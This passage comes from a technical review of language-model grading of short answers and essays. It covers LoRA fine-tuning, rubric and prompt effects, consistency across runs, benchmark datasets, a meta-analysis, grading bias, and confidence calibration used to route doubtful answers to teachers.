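The method always returns a mark the scale allows, uses no random sampling and gives a confidence, which Raikote and colleagues then adjust by temperature scaling (discussed below). Sun and colleagues object that writing out a score token by token is a wasteful way to choose among a few levels. The objection is weaker here because all the candidate replies follow the same prompt, which the program processes only once.

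### Training a small set of added weights

Qwen-2.5-7B has about seven billion weights, too many for most schools or research groups to retrain in full. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before A and B were added.

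Raikote and colleagues use a rank of 16 and double the product BA before adding it. One attention matrix in their model is 3,584 by 3,584, or about 12.8 million weights. The matching A and B together have 114,688 weights, less than 1 percent as many. LoRA rests on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task requires changes in only a few directions. Hu and colleagues found support for this on general language benchmarks, where a RoBERTa model with 0.3 million trained weights averaged 87.2, compared with 86.4 when all 125 million weights were trained.

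LoRA mainly saves memory, because training has to store extra values for every weight it changes. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Fine-tuning on 3,770 data-mining answers took Raikote and colleagues about 90 minutes on two workstation graphics cards. The added weights are small enough to store separately, so a school could keep one base model and a small file for each subject. LoRA also works for models that don't generate text, and Sun and colleagues use it for their larger classifiers and rubric-retrieval models.

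### Prompting and fine-tuning

With prompting, the prompt contains the scoring standard as written criteria, a sample solution or a few scored answers. This method needs little or no scored data, and a teacher can change the standard in a minute. Fine-tuning instead trains the standard into the model's weights. It requires scored answers and retraining whenever the standard changes, but the prompts can be short. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) describes scorers in live use, such as that of the Duolingo English Test, as typically fine-tuned.

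How many scored answers does fine-tuning need? Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, used 148 training examples from a tutoring system. Each prompt contained up to 40 scored answers to the same lesson, and the model had to decide which concepts a new answer showed. They tested on three lessons that they had kept out of training:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
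|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompting only | 0.812 | 0.936 | 0.550 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.789 | 0.749 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompting only | 0.587 | 0.493 | 0.106 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.571 | 0.459 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with added artificial examples | 0.721 | 0.663 | 0.650 | 0.653 |

Precision is the share of the concepts the model credited that the expert also credited. Recall is the share of the concepts the expert credited that the model also credited, and F1 combines the two. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's F1, which Walsh and colleagues present as a gain, but lowered its accuracy. It mainly made the model more generous, so the model missed fewer concepts but gave more undeserved credit. Whether that is better depends on which error is worse.

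The Llama model needed more data. About 1,000 examples written by another language model, at a cost of 45 cents, raised its F1 from 0.408 to 0.653. All of these models date from 2024. Walsh and colleagues ran 17,820 test prompts, but the prompts reuse only 220 student responses.

Chu and colleagues revise the scoring criteria and leave the model's weights unchanged. Their program scores a batch of answers with GPT-4o-mini, finds the most frequent confusions, such as giving a 1 to answers that should get a 0, and has the model diagnose each one separately. It then writes new rules. For a task in which teachers comment on a pupil's reasoning, one rule gives 0 to vague praise that cites nothing from the pupil's work. The program tests the new versions and repeats the cycle up to six times, which costs about $2 per task. Averaged over three datasets, Cohen's kappa rose from 0.22 with the expert's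 original rubric to 0.56. The method still needs scored answers, and with 20 percent of each dataset set aside for testing, many tasks had only 40 to 50 test answers. Unlike changed weights, the new rules are in plain language, so a teacher can check them.

Fine-tuning did better than prompting on Raikote and colleagues' data-mining answers, but the result depends on what the prompt contains. In *Graph RAG for Automated Short Answer Grading with Feedback*, Xu and Corter (2026) used a program to find relevant facts in an instructor-checked collection and add them to the prompt. This method was generally more accurate than a fine-tuned baseline. Accuracy also improved when the prompt told the model to use the rubric's steps of 0.25 points, which is a way of dividing a number into levels by instruction.

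### What the criteria and the official answer contribute

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed parts of the rubric to see which ones mattered. The main experiment used 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave six sets of answers. Lin added an empty set and a set of official answers. Each of the six model configurations then graded all eight sets three times, which gave 3,456 grades.

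The removal test used 12 of the questions and a further 1,152 grades. Lin measured agreement among the six judges with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers. The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when the judges had the official answer but no criteria. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4 percent of full marks. Without the official answer, judges could still separate good from bad answers to a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves, but not to questions where they needed the official answer.

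Lin concludes that nearly all the benefit comes from the official answer rather than the criteria. The evidence for this is weaker for student answers, because models wrote all the answers and no human marker scored them. The six models averaged between 79 and 93 percent of full marks, so the set probably contained few half-right answers. Criteria matter most for those answers because they fix what a partial answer is worth. Three essay questions among the 12 had no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with neither.

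Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on answers by real pupils, with human scores for comparison. They prompted five models with the answer and the names of the levels, such as "partially correct", and then added the written criteria. The figures are macro-F1 in percent, which is F1 computed for each level and averaged, on questions from the unseen-question test:

| Model | Whole answer, level names | Whole answer, with criteria | Skills, level names | Skills, with criteria |
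|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 48.4 | 28.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.7 | 45.9 | 48.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0 | 60.6 | 34.4 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.0 | 60.2 | 54.1 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.3 | 64.0 | 43.9 | 57.6 |

The criteria helped the three stronger models a great deal with whole answers, but they made both Llama models worse at scoring skills. GPT-5-mini improved on skills, but its QWK rose only from 0.218 to 0.238. The gains on whole answers probably overstate the value of the criteria themselves. The prompts with only level names did not include the question either, so some of the improvement must come from the criteria revealing what the pupils had to do.

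When Sun and colleagues then added the question and the sample solution to the criteria, macro-F1 on whole answers rose or fell by at most 2.4 points. Lin similarly found that criteria added little once the judges had the official answer, so either criteria or a reference answer may be enough to convey most of the standard.

A more detailed rubric does not always improve scoring. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, gave four models a full rubric, a simplified one or none for essays by English learners. Three models scored about as accurately with the simplified rubric as with the full one, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse as the detail increased. General guidance can also make scoring worse when the prompt already includes scored answers. In Raikote and colleagues' tests, verbal score bands raised the QWK of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.289 to 0.425 with no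 scored answers in the prompt, but lowered it from 0.603 to 0.506 with five.

### Consistency between runs and agreement with people

Lin's intraclass correlation measures whether judges agree with one another, not whether they agree with a teacher. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) similarly distinguishes agreement with a human expert from consistency, meaning that the model gives the same papers the same scores in a separate session. A program that gives every answer a 1 is perfectly consistent. The candidate-mark method of *CHiL(L)Grader* is also consistent, apart from small numerical differences between machines, because it involves no sampling, but this consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

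Models that generate their replies vary more. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports four gradings of the same 435 geometry exams, each worth 40 points. Between any two runs, a student's total was the same in 67.5 percent of comparisons and differed by more than a point in about 23 percent. The class average ranged only from 15.09 to 15.18, and the correlation with human graders was about 0.96 in every run. A school that looked only at the average and the correlation would miss the variation in individual students' scores. In Lin's experiment, 73 percent of repeated grades were identical.

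Averaging several runs reduces this noise, and some systems do it routinely. *iRULER* (2026), a tool for revising essays, treats five runs of GPT-4.1 as five raters to measure consistency, then compares their average with expert scores (QWK 0.68). Averaging does not remove a bias shared by all the runs, and the same is true of human markers. Suppose a model is 60 points too strict on a 1,000-point scale and its runs also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 40. The typical error (root mean square) is 72 points for one run and 63 for the average of five, and averaging more runs cannot bring it below 60.

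*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found such biases when twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, at least three times each. One or two runs per essay were enough for good consistency, but correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. The models' average strictness differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, even between models that correlated equally well with human scores. Replacing a model with a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points.

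Lin, by contrast, found that the choice of judge explained only 0.2 percent of the variance in scores. The results probably differ mainly because most of Lin's questions had an official answer, while Sunkavalli's models had to judge essays by general criteria. Lin's models were also newer.

Sunkavalli corrects each model's strictness using 30 to 100 essays that people have scored. In the worst case, this cut the share of students whom the model wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56 to 10 percent. After the correction, the models still disagreed with people about particular essays.

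## How agreement varies across datasets and questions

Researchers test scoring models on a fairly small number of collections, and a model can agree closely with human markers on one and poorly on another. These are the collections behind most of the results below:

| Collection | Subject | Writers | Size | Scores | Test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP-SAS | Science and reading, 10 questions | American school pupils | about 22,000 answers | up to 3 points | Unseen answers |
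| SciEntsBank | 15 areas of science, 197 questions | Pupils in grades 3 to 6 | 10,804 answers | Five categories | Unseen answers, unseen questions, unseen subject areas |
| Beetle | Basic electricity and electronics, 56 questions | University students | about 3,000 answers | Categories, as in SciEntsBank | Unseen answers, unseen questions |
| EngSAF | 25 engineering courses, 119 questions | University students | 5,798 answers | 0 to 2 | 980 unseen answers, 763 to unseen questions |
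| DAMI | Data mining | Master's students | 4,031 answers | 0 to 5, 8 or 10 | 177 unseen answers, 84 to unseen questions |
| ALICE | Biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, 112 questions | German school pupils | 16,572 answers | 0 to 2 for the whole answer | 2,695 unseen answers, 3,096 to unseen questions |
| ASAP essays | Eight writing tasks | American pupils in grades 7 to 10 | about 13,000 essays | From 0–3 to 0–60, depending on the task | Held-out essays |
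| PERSUADE 2.0 | Argumentative writing | American pupils in grades 6 to 12 | about 26,000 essays | 1 to 6 | Held-out essays |
| ASAP 2.0 | Essays based on source texts | American secondary pupils | about 25,000 essays | up to 6 | Held-out essays |

The test data limit what a result can show. ASAP-SAS has the same ten questions in training and test, so even a perfect result would not show how well a model scores answers to a new question. Seuti and Ray Choudhury point out that the human scores for the original ASAP test essays are not public. Most studies therefore divide the remaining essays into parts and test on each part in turn after training on the others.

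Raikote and colleagues used the same method, a fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B, on three of the collections. Before the model learned from any teacher corrections, its QWK was 0.669 on DAMI, 0.584 on the first part of the EngSAF test and 0.305 on the first part of the SciEntsBank test. DAMI had the lowest exact agreement of the three because its scales are the longest. The low QWK on SciEntsBank has at least two possible causes. All of its test questions were new to the model, and its "marks" are category labels rather than true marks.

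### Categories that are not marks

Annotators gave each SciEntsBank answer one of five labels: correct, partially correct but incomplete, contradictory (it conflicts with the reference answer), irrelevant, or non-domain (the pupil wrote something like "I don't know"). QWK requires ordered labels, but these have no natural order because a contradictory answer is not clearly better or worse than an irrelevant one.

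Raikote and colleagues describe SciEntsBank as graded from 0 to 4 and report QWK on it, but they don't state which label became which mark. They cite nkazi's *SciEntsBank*, a copy on Hugging Face that numbers the labels 0 for correct, 1 for contradictory, 2 for partially correct, 3 for irrelevant and 4 for non-domain.

These numbers can't have served directly as marks. Under this numbering, a 4 would mean non-domain, and none of the 733 test answers to unseen questions are non-domain. Yet Raikote and colleagues report that their model gave too few 4s, and they take a 4 to be a high-quality answer. A 4 therefore probably means "correct", the label of 301 of the 733 answers. The order of the other labels is unclear.

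The order can change the result a great deal. Suppose a scorer labels 60 of the correct answers "partially correct" and 60 of the partially correct ones "correct", and gets the other 613 right. Exact agreement is 84 percent whatever the order, but QWK is not:

| Labels from mark 4 down to mark 0 | QWK |
|---|---|
| Correct, contradictory, partially correct, irrelevant, non-domain (nkazi's numbering reversed) | 0.79 |
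| Correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant, non-domain | 0.95 |

Seuti and Ray Choudhury avoid the problem by treating SciEntsBank and Beetle as classification tasks and reporting F1. They merge the five labels into three (correct, contradictory, incorrect) or two (correct, incorrect). Both versions count partially correct answers as incorrect, which few teachers would do.

### What 890 results on ten questions have in common

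ASAP-SAS has attracted enough studies for a statistical comparison. In a meta-analysis of March 2026, Hardy collected 890 results, each the QWK of one model, trained or prompted in one way, on one of the ten questions. Many come from the same study or the same model, so they are not 890 independent pieces of evidence. Hardy's regression allows for this:

atanh(QWK) = effects of the features + deviation of the model + deviation of the study + deviation of the training method + error

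The function atanh is the Fisher transformation introduced above. The features include whether the question tests reading or science, whether the model is decoder-only, the model's size, and how well two human markers agree on the question. A decoder-only model, such as GPT, processes text from left to right and learns to predict the next token. An encoder, such as BERT, uses the context on both sides of each word. The three deviations can differ from question to question, because a model may do well on question 3 and badly on question 7.

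Hardy fitted seven versions, from simple to very detailed. The main results are as follows, with negative numbers meaning lower agreement:

| Feature | Final version, with 95 percent interval | Range over all seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading question | −0.21 (−0.37 to −0.03) | −0.23 to −0.21 |
| Decoder-only model | −0.37 (−0.58 to −0.14) | −0.46 to −0.14 |
| Larger model | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.10) | −0.07 to 0.07 |
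| Higher human-human agreement | 0.00 (−0.27 to 0.28) | −0.02 to 0.03 |

The reading effect is the most solid of these, since it hardly changes between versions and its interval excludes zero in all of them. Hardy attributes the effect to reading questions depending more on meaning and less on particular words. The decoder effect is always negative, but its magnitude varies threefold, and its interval includes zero in four of the seven versions. The effect of size changes sign between versions.

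Hardy warns readers to trust only the direction of the effects, not their magnitude, but the abstract says decoder-only models score 0.37 below encoders. That figure comes from converting the estimated difference of −0.39 on the transformed scale back by itself, so it is not the drop in QWK. The drop depends on the starting point. For example, a QWK of 0.75 would fall to 0.52, and a QWK of 0.90 to 0.79.

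There are also reasons to doubt that the architecture causes the drop. An encoder can't score anything until someone has trained it on scored answers, whereas many studies only prompt a decoder. Hardy's deviations for training method partly correct for this. Hardy also acknowledges that vocabulary size and tokenization tend to vary with model family.

Hardy found, surprisingly, no link between how much people disagreed when scoring a question and how hard it was for the models. Some of the questions that people scored most consistently were among the hardest for the models. The comparison covers only ten questions, so a moderate link could still exist. But a school can't assume that a model will score a question well just because its teachers rarely disagree on it.

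The features together explain only about 24 percent of the variance in the results. Adding the deviations brings this to 88 percent, so most of the variation comes from particular combinations of question, model, study and training method. For several questions, the study and the training method made more difference than the model. Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite Jiang and Bosch (2024), in which GPT-4's QWK on the ASAP short answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.82 depending on the question.

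Published results may also be too favourable. Hardy notes that nearly all the other papers using this dataset left out either QWK or some of the ten questions, and suspects that the omissions were meant to hide poor results. Readers can't check this from the papers, but it is a reason to ask for the QWK on all ten questions.

### Decoders that do not write

*ALICE* gives a different picture of decoder-only models. Sun and colleagues compared two encoders related to BERT, XLM-RoBERTa-Long and mmBERT, with four small versions of Llama 3.2, a decoder-only model. The Llama models wrote nothing. Each served either as a classifier or in the rubric-retrieval design. Sun and colleagues also prompted larger models without training them, but only on unseen questions. The best macro-F1 in each group, in percent, was:

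| Task | Test | Best encoder | Best small Llama | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Unseen answers | 72.1 | 76.7 | – |
| Whole answer | Unseen questions | 62.2 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Concepts | Unseen answers | 70.1 | 72.5 | – |
| Concepts | Unseen questions | 53.7 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| Skills | Unseen answers | 70.8 | 71.8 | – |
| Skills | Unseen questions | 60.6 | 65.4 | 60.3 |

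Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had the best results on whole answers, 76.7 on unseen answers and 69.5 on unseen questions, by matching answers to level descriptions with the question and sample solution as context. The comparison slightly favours the Llama models because the table shows their best test-set result from 16 set-ups, but the encoders' best from only eight. The Llama models are also larger. Still, they score higher than the encoders in every row, with the largest margin on unseen questions.

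This is compatible with Hardy's results if the problem is how researchers use decoders. Most decoders in short-answer research write their score as text, often without training on scored answers. The Llama models on *ALICE* trained on 10,781 scored answers and only had to rank two to four descriptions. The two studies also differ in language, subject and measure, so comparing them doesn't settle whether this explanation is right.

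The best scorer did about 7 points worse on new questions when scoring whole answers and 12 points worse when scoring concepts. The criteria helped most with concepts. Four of the six classifiers that received only the answer, the sample solution and the name of the concept had a macro-F1 of about 55 on unseen answers, and adding the criteria raised them to between 69 and 72. Macro-F1 gives each of the four levels equal weight, so getting one level wrong every time removes a quarter of the total, even if very few pupils are at that level. Since 55 is about three quarters of 72, these classifiers probably did this without the criteria.

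### A competition on German science answers

A public competition at BEA 2026, a workshop on language technology for education, tested entrants on an earlier version of the same data. Its four tracks covered unseen answers and unseen questions, each scored on two or three levels. Gombert, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring*, found that language models adapted to the task did best on all four tracks, but still call unseen questions a central challenge.

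The winners came from IWM, a German research institute on learning with media. Its announcement, *AI grades student answers* (2026), describes the aim as reliable scoring of pupils' short answers with detailed criteria. The team fine-tuned Qwen models with LoRA, rewrote the criteria as checklists and decision trees, added background knowledge to the input and took a vote across several models. Because they used these methods together, it is hard to tell which helped most.

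In *WSE Research at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2*, Gwozdz and Both (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and reached a QWK of 0.769 on the trial data. Gemini 3 Flash, the best commercial model they prompted without fine-tuning, reached 0.748. This is a small gain for the effort of training, although a school that runs its own model also avoids sending answers to a company. In the official test, combining several scorers helped on familiar questions, while larger single models did better on new ones.

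In *ASLAN at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2*, Bexte, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a simpler method worked best on familiar questions, ahead of both ordinary classifiers and prompted language models. It scores a new answer according to the most similar answers to the same question that people have already scored. For new questions, they relied mainly on prompting.

### Prompting against fine-tuning on DAMI

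Raikote and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on the data-mining answers. "Lecture notes" in the table means that a program searched the course notes for the three passages most similar to the question and added them to the prompt.

| Method | Model | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no scored examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.289 |
| Detailed prompt, no scored examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 |
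| Basic prompt, three scored examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.587 |
| Basic prompt, five scored examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.603 |
| Lecture notes, no scored examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.443 |
| Lecture notes, three scored examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 |
| Fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.547 |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.669 |
| Fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.677 |

Raikote and colleagues conclude that pretrained models can't reliably grade without adaptation, citing 0.289 as evidence. Their appendix reports a better result without examples, 0.477, from a prompt that tells the model to judge correctness, completeness and clarity. Scored examples help too, and the gain from fine-tuning is smaller than the 0.289 figure suggests. Fine-tuning raises Llama 3.1 8B from 0.603 with prompting to 0.677. With 261 test answers, the 95 percent intervals from Fisher's z overlap, at 0.52 to 0.67 and 0.61 to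 0.74. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B gains more, from 0.416 with its best prompt to 0.547. The paper reports no prompting results for Qwen, the model Raikote and colleagues chose, so its gain from fine-tuning is unknown.

Lecture notes made scoring worse when the prompt already had scored examples. Raikote and colleagues suggest that notes help a model recall facts but don't show it how strictly to mark. Xu and Corter found that retrieved facts improved scoring, but this may have depended on their instructor-checked collection and a prompt that gave the marking steps.

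Adding scored examples doesn't always help. Hardy cites a study in which no GPT model improved on ASAP-SAS with more examples, and many got worse. The effect seems to depend on the task. *Using k-Shot Prompting with Large k* (Sternik, Laarmann-Quante and Drackert, 2026) reports results on a German test in which learners see a sentence briefly and then write it from memory. Accuracy rose significantly as the number of examples increased from 1 to 700, and the examples worked better than the written criteria alone. But accuracy also depended on which examples the prompt included, and even with many examples the model did no better than older methods based on rules or on BERT.

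The QWKs on DAMI are not comparable with those on other datasets. The test set has about five answers per question, too few to compute a separate QWK for each, so these figures must pool questions worth 5, 8 and 10 marks, which can inflate them. Raikote and colleagues also list 0.882 for their full system in the same comparison, but that figure covers only the roughly one third of answers the system was confident enough to keep.

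### Overmarking

Llama 3.1 8B has the highest QWK of the fine-tuned models in the table, at 0.677 against Qwen's 0.669, but Raikote and colleagues rejected it because it marked too generously. They report that its marks averaged 1.87 points above the teachers', while Qwen's averaged only 0.03 above. The QWK difference is far too small to matter on 261 answers, so it was reasonable to decide on other grounds.

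However, the paper's main text and results table give the figure of 1.87 for Llama 3.1 8B, while its appendix gives it for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. According to the appendix, both models overmarked severely, so Llama 3.1 8B was probably too generous, but it is unclear by how much.

An average error of 1.87 marks is serious on this exam. On a 5-mark question, an error of that size would give a student who deserves 2 marks about 4. If teachers' marks had a standard deviation of 3 (an invented figure), the standardised difference would be 0.62, about four times the limit of 0.15 that testing organisations use.

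But overmarking by a constant amount is one of the easier errors to correct, because one can subtract it. If we again assume a standard deviation of 3 for both the teachers' and the model's marks, a QWK of 0.677 with an offset of 1.87 implies a correlation of 0.81, by the formula for QWK from means and variances. Subtracting 1.87 from every mark would then raise QWK to about 0.81. On these assumptions, the rejected model ranked the students better than Qwen did and needed only an adjustment like the one Sunkavalli made for the Brazilian essays.

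The real gain would be smaller if the model overmarked some answers more than others. This is likely because an answer that deserves 5 out of 5 can't receive a higher mark, so the excess must fall on weaker answers. Raikote and colleagues don't break the offset down by mark. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so Qwen's average error of 0.03 doesn't prove that it marks fairly. If half the students deserve 1 out of 5 and half deserve 5, a model that gives everyone 3 has an average error of zero.

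Whether a model grades too harshly or too leniently also depends on the material. Qwen was nearly neutral on DAMI but gave too few top marks on SciEntsBank. Among the studies that Seuti and Ray Choudhury review, one found rubric-based models too lenient on engineering answers, and another found that several large models overrated middling essays. Two others found scores that were too high in some languages or subjects and too low in others. A school therefore has to measure the bias on its own students' answers.

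The harm from a constant offset depends on how the marks are used. If a machine marks a whole class and the marks are used only to rank students, the offset does not affect the ranking. It does matter when there is a pass mark. It also matters when a machine marks some answers and teachers mark the rest, because students gain an advantage if the machine marks their answers more leniently than a teacher would.

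### Half-right answers

On the three datasets with the most detailed error analyses, the middle rubric levels are the hardest to score. On *ALICE*, this was true for every type of scorer. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open-weight language models on SciEntsBank and Beetle using item response theory, which testing organisations use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. Here the models take the place of the students and the answers take the place of the questions. The probability that a model grades an answer correctly rises with the model's ability and falls with the answer's difficulty.

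The method can distinguish between models with similar average accuracy. One model might be right on 95 percent of easy answers and 55 percent of hard ones, and another on 80 and 70 percent. If half of the answers are easy, both are right 75 percent of the time. Cong and colleagues found differences of this kind. On hard answers, the models' mistakes centred on the label "partially correct but incomplete", as if the models defaulted to the middle label when uncertain. Hard answers tended to resemble the reference answer less, contradict it more and differ from other answers.

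Newer models also score partly correct answers less reliably. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues) compared GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 with a fine-tuned BERT-type model and a human expert on several hundred answers to two open biology questions. The first three models were each prompted with a few scored examples. The human expert agreed well with the reference scores at every level of answer quality. The models agreed well on completely right and completely wrong answers but much less on those in between. The drop was largest for the prompted models and smallest for the fine-tuned one.

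This evidence comes from only two questions, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are no longer the newest models. Lin's study of Taiwanese examinations used later models but had no human scores, so it can't show whether the weakness on half-right answers has gone. If it persists, it would disadvantage students who are still learning the material, and agreement on a dataset would depend on how many half-right answers it contains. Any scorer will show high agreement on a test in which most pupils either know the answer or leave it blank.

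### Essays

Seuti and Ray Choudhury's *S-GRADES* tests GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on both essays and short answers, using the same six prompting strategies throughout. The strategies combined scored examples, general scoring rules and a search for the best explanation of what the student knew. QWK on the essay sets ranged from 0.10 on ASAP++ to 0.96 on the ASAP essays, both with GPT-4o-mini.

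The 0.96 is implausibly high as a measure of essay scoring, since it exceeds Uto's estimated average ceiling of 0.926 for the eight ASAP tasks. Seuti and Ray Choudhury don't state whether they pooled the tasks, but pooling would explain the 0.96, because the longest scale runs to 60 and the shortest to 3. If the eight sets were equally large and human scores were spread evenly over each range, a program that gave every essay the middle of its task's range, without reading it, would have a pooled QWK of 0.78. Real scores bunch together more, which would raise that figure. All three models scored above 0.75 on this dataset.

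ASAP++ supports this reading. It consists of ASAP essays that other researchers also scored for separate traits, and its scores in *S-GRADES* run from 0 to 6. The benchmark's highest and lowest essay results therefore come from much the same essays.

The suspect figure also affects the comparison between essays and short answers. Seuti and Ray Choudhury report an average QWK of 0.42 to 0.43 on essays and 0.34 to 0.43 on short answers, and conclude that short answers are harder. If the ASAP essays contribute about 0.94, the other five essay datasets average only about 0.32, below the short-answer range. On this evidence, neither kind of writing is clearly easier for a prompted model.

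On some datasets, agreement depended heavily on the prompt. Llama 4 Scout's QWK on one set of IELTS essays was 0.64 when the prompt combined examples with scoring rules and 0.27 when it combined examples with the search for explanations. On a set of 198 engineering answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's QWK was −0.20 (worse than chance) with examples alone and 0.26 with rules alone.

Examples from the wrong dataset could also sharply reduce agreement. When the five examples for the ASAP essays came from ASAP 2.0, Llama 4 Scout lost 96 percent of its QWK, while GPT-4o-mini lost 5 percent. Llama most likely copied the scale of the examples, where the top score is 6, and so gave single-digit scores to essays marked out of 60. Seuti and Ray Choudhury drew these examples only once, so the exact losses may differ with another draw.

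Reliability also varies over time for models that a company hosts and may update. Pack and colleagues (2024), whose work Seuti and Ray Choudhury review, found that GPT-4's reliability on essays by English learners fell from 0.843 to 0.779 over 90 days.

Most of these comparisons use one or two human markers as the standard. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) uses a much better one, based on English learners' essays that up to 80 trained raters scored on ten aspects of writing. The scores were corrected for each rater's strictness and then averaged. The paper uses this standard to test how well language models and single human raters identify which aspects of a learner's writing are weak or strong compared with the rest of that learner's work. Three language models, prompted without examples, tended to identify weaknesses better than a single human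 rater on several aspects, while the human raters were better at identifying strengths.

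## Confidence scores and the routing of doubtful answers to people

A school that knows a scorer is right 80 percent of the time still doesn't know which answers it scored wrongly. Developers try to find them by attaching a confidence to each score. A program accepts the scores with high confidence and sends the other answers to a teacher. The share it accepts is called the coverage, and the teacher saves time only on those answers.

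Raikote and colleagues built their system, CHiL(L)Grader, around this idea. It works through an exam in batches:

1. The fine-tuned model gives a probability for every possible mark. The highest one is its raw confidence.
2. The program rescales the probabilities with a number called the temperature, which it has fitted on the calibration set.
3. It compares the rescaled confidence with a threshold and accepts the mark if the confidence is at least that high.
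4. A teacher marks the remaining answers.
5. The model trains again on the teacher's marks, mixed with older examples so that it doesn't forget them.
6. The program fits the temperature again and moves on to the next batch.

### Temperature scaling

A model's raw confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), a mathematical study of temperature scaling, notes that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on large amounts of text. Later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before the answer make calibration worse.

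Temperature scaling divides the value z(g) of each mark, which is the logarithm of its probability, by a single number T before the softmax:

P(g) = exp(z(g)/T) / Σ exp(z(h)/T), where the sum runs over all possible marks h

Take the invented 10-mark answer from above, for which the model gave 0.40 to a mark of 8. The other two temperatures here are the ones that Raikote and colleagues fitted for data mining and for engineering:

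| Temperature | Mark 8 | Mark 10 | Mark 9 | Mark 7 | Mark 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.337 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.816 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities and one above 1 flattens them. The mark stays at 8 in every row, so temperature scaling leaves QWK on the whole test set unchanged, but it does affect the routing. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would accept this answer at a temperature of 0.337 and send it to the teacher at the other two temperatures.

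In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate online content, temperature scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and did not change the order of the items by confidence. That order is guaranteed to stay the same only when there are two possible outcomes. Suppose a model marks two pupils' answers to a 5-mark question. For the first answer, it gives probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 to two marks and 0.01 to a third. For the second, it gives 0.45 to one mark and 0.11 to each of the other five. At a temperature of 0.337, the model's confidence rises to 0.51 for the first answer and 0.93 for the second, so the second now ranks above the first. When a question has many possible marks, the temperature therefore also influences which answers a teacher sees.

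### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares, in each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct scores:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. With 100 answers in three bins, the calculation might look like this:

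| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.65 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.11. Because it uses absolute differences, it doesn't show that the model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two. It also depends on how the answers are binned. With all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence would be 0.76, the accuracy 0.69 and the ECE only 0.07.

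Partly for this reason, *PaperScorer* (2026), which predicts whether conferences accept research papers, chooses its temperature by minimising the average of −log p for the correct outcome, which needs no bins, rather than ECE. Raikote and colleagues minimise ECE, computed with ten bins, by trying every temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.001. With about 1,900 candidates and a few hundred answers, the lowest ECE they find may be partly due to luck.

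Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a small sample, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. If 260 answers were spread evenly over ten bins, this variation alone would produce an ECE of about 0.06.

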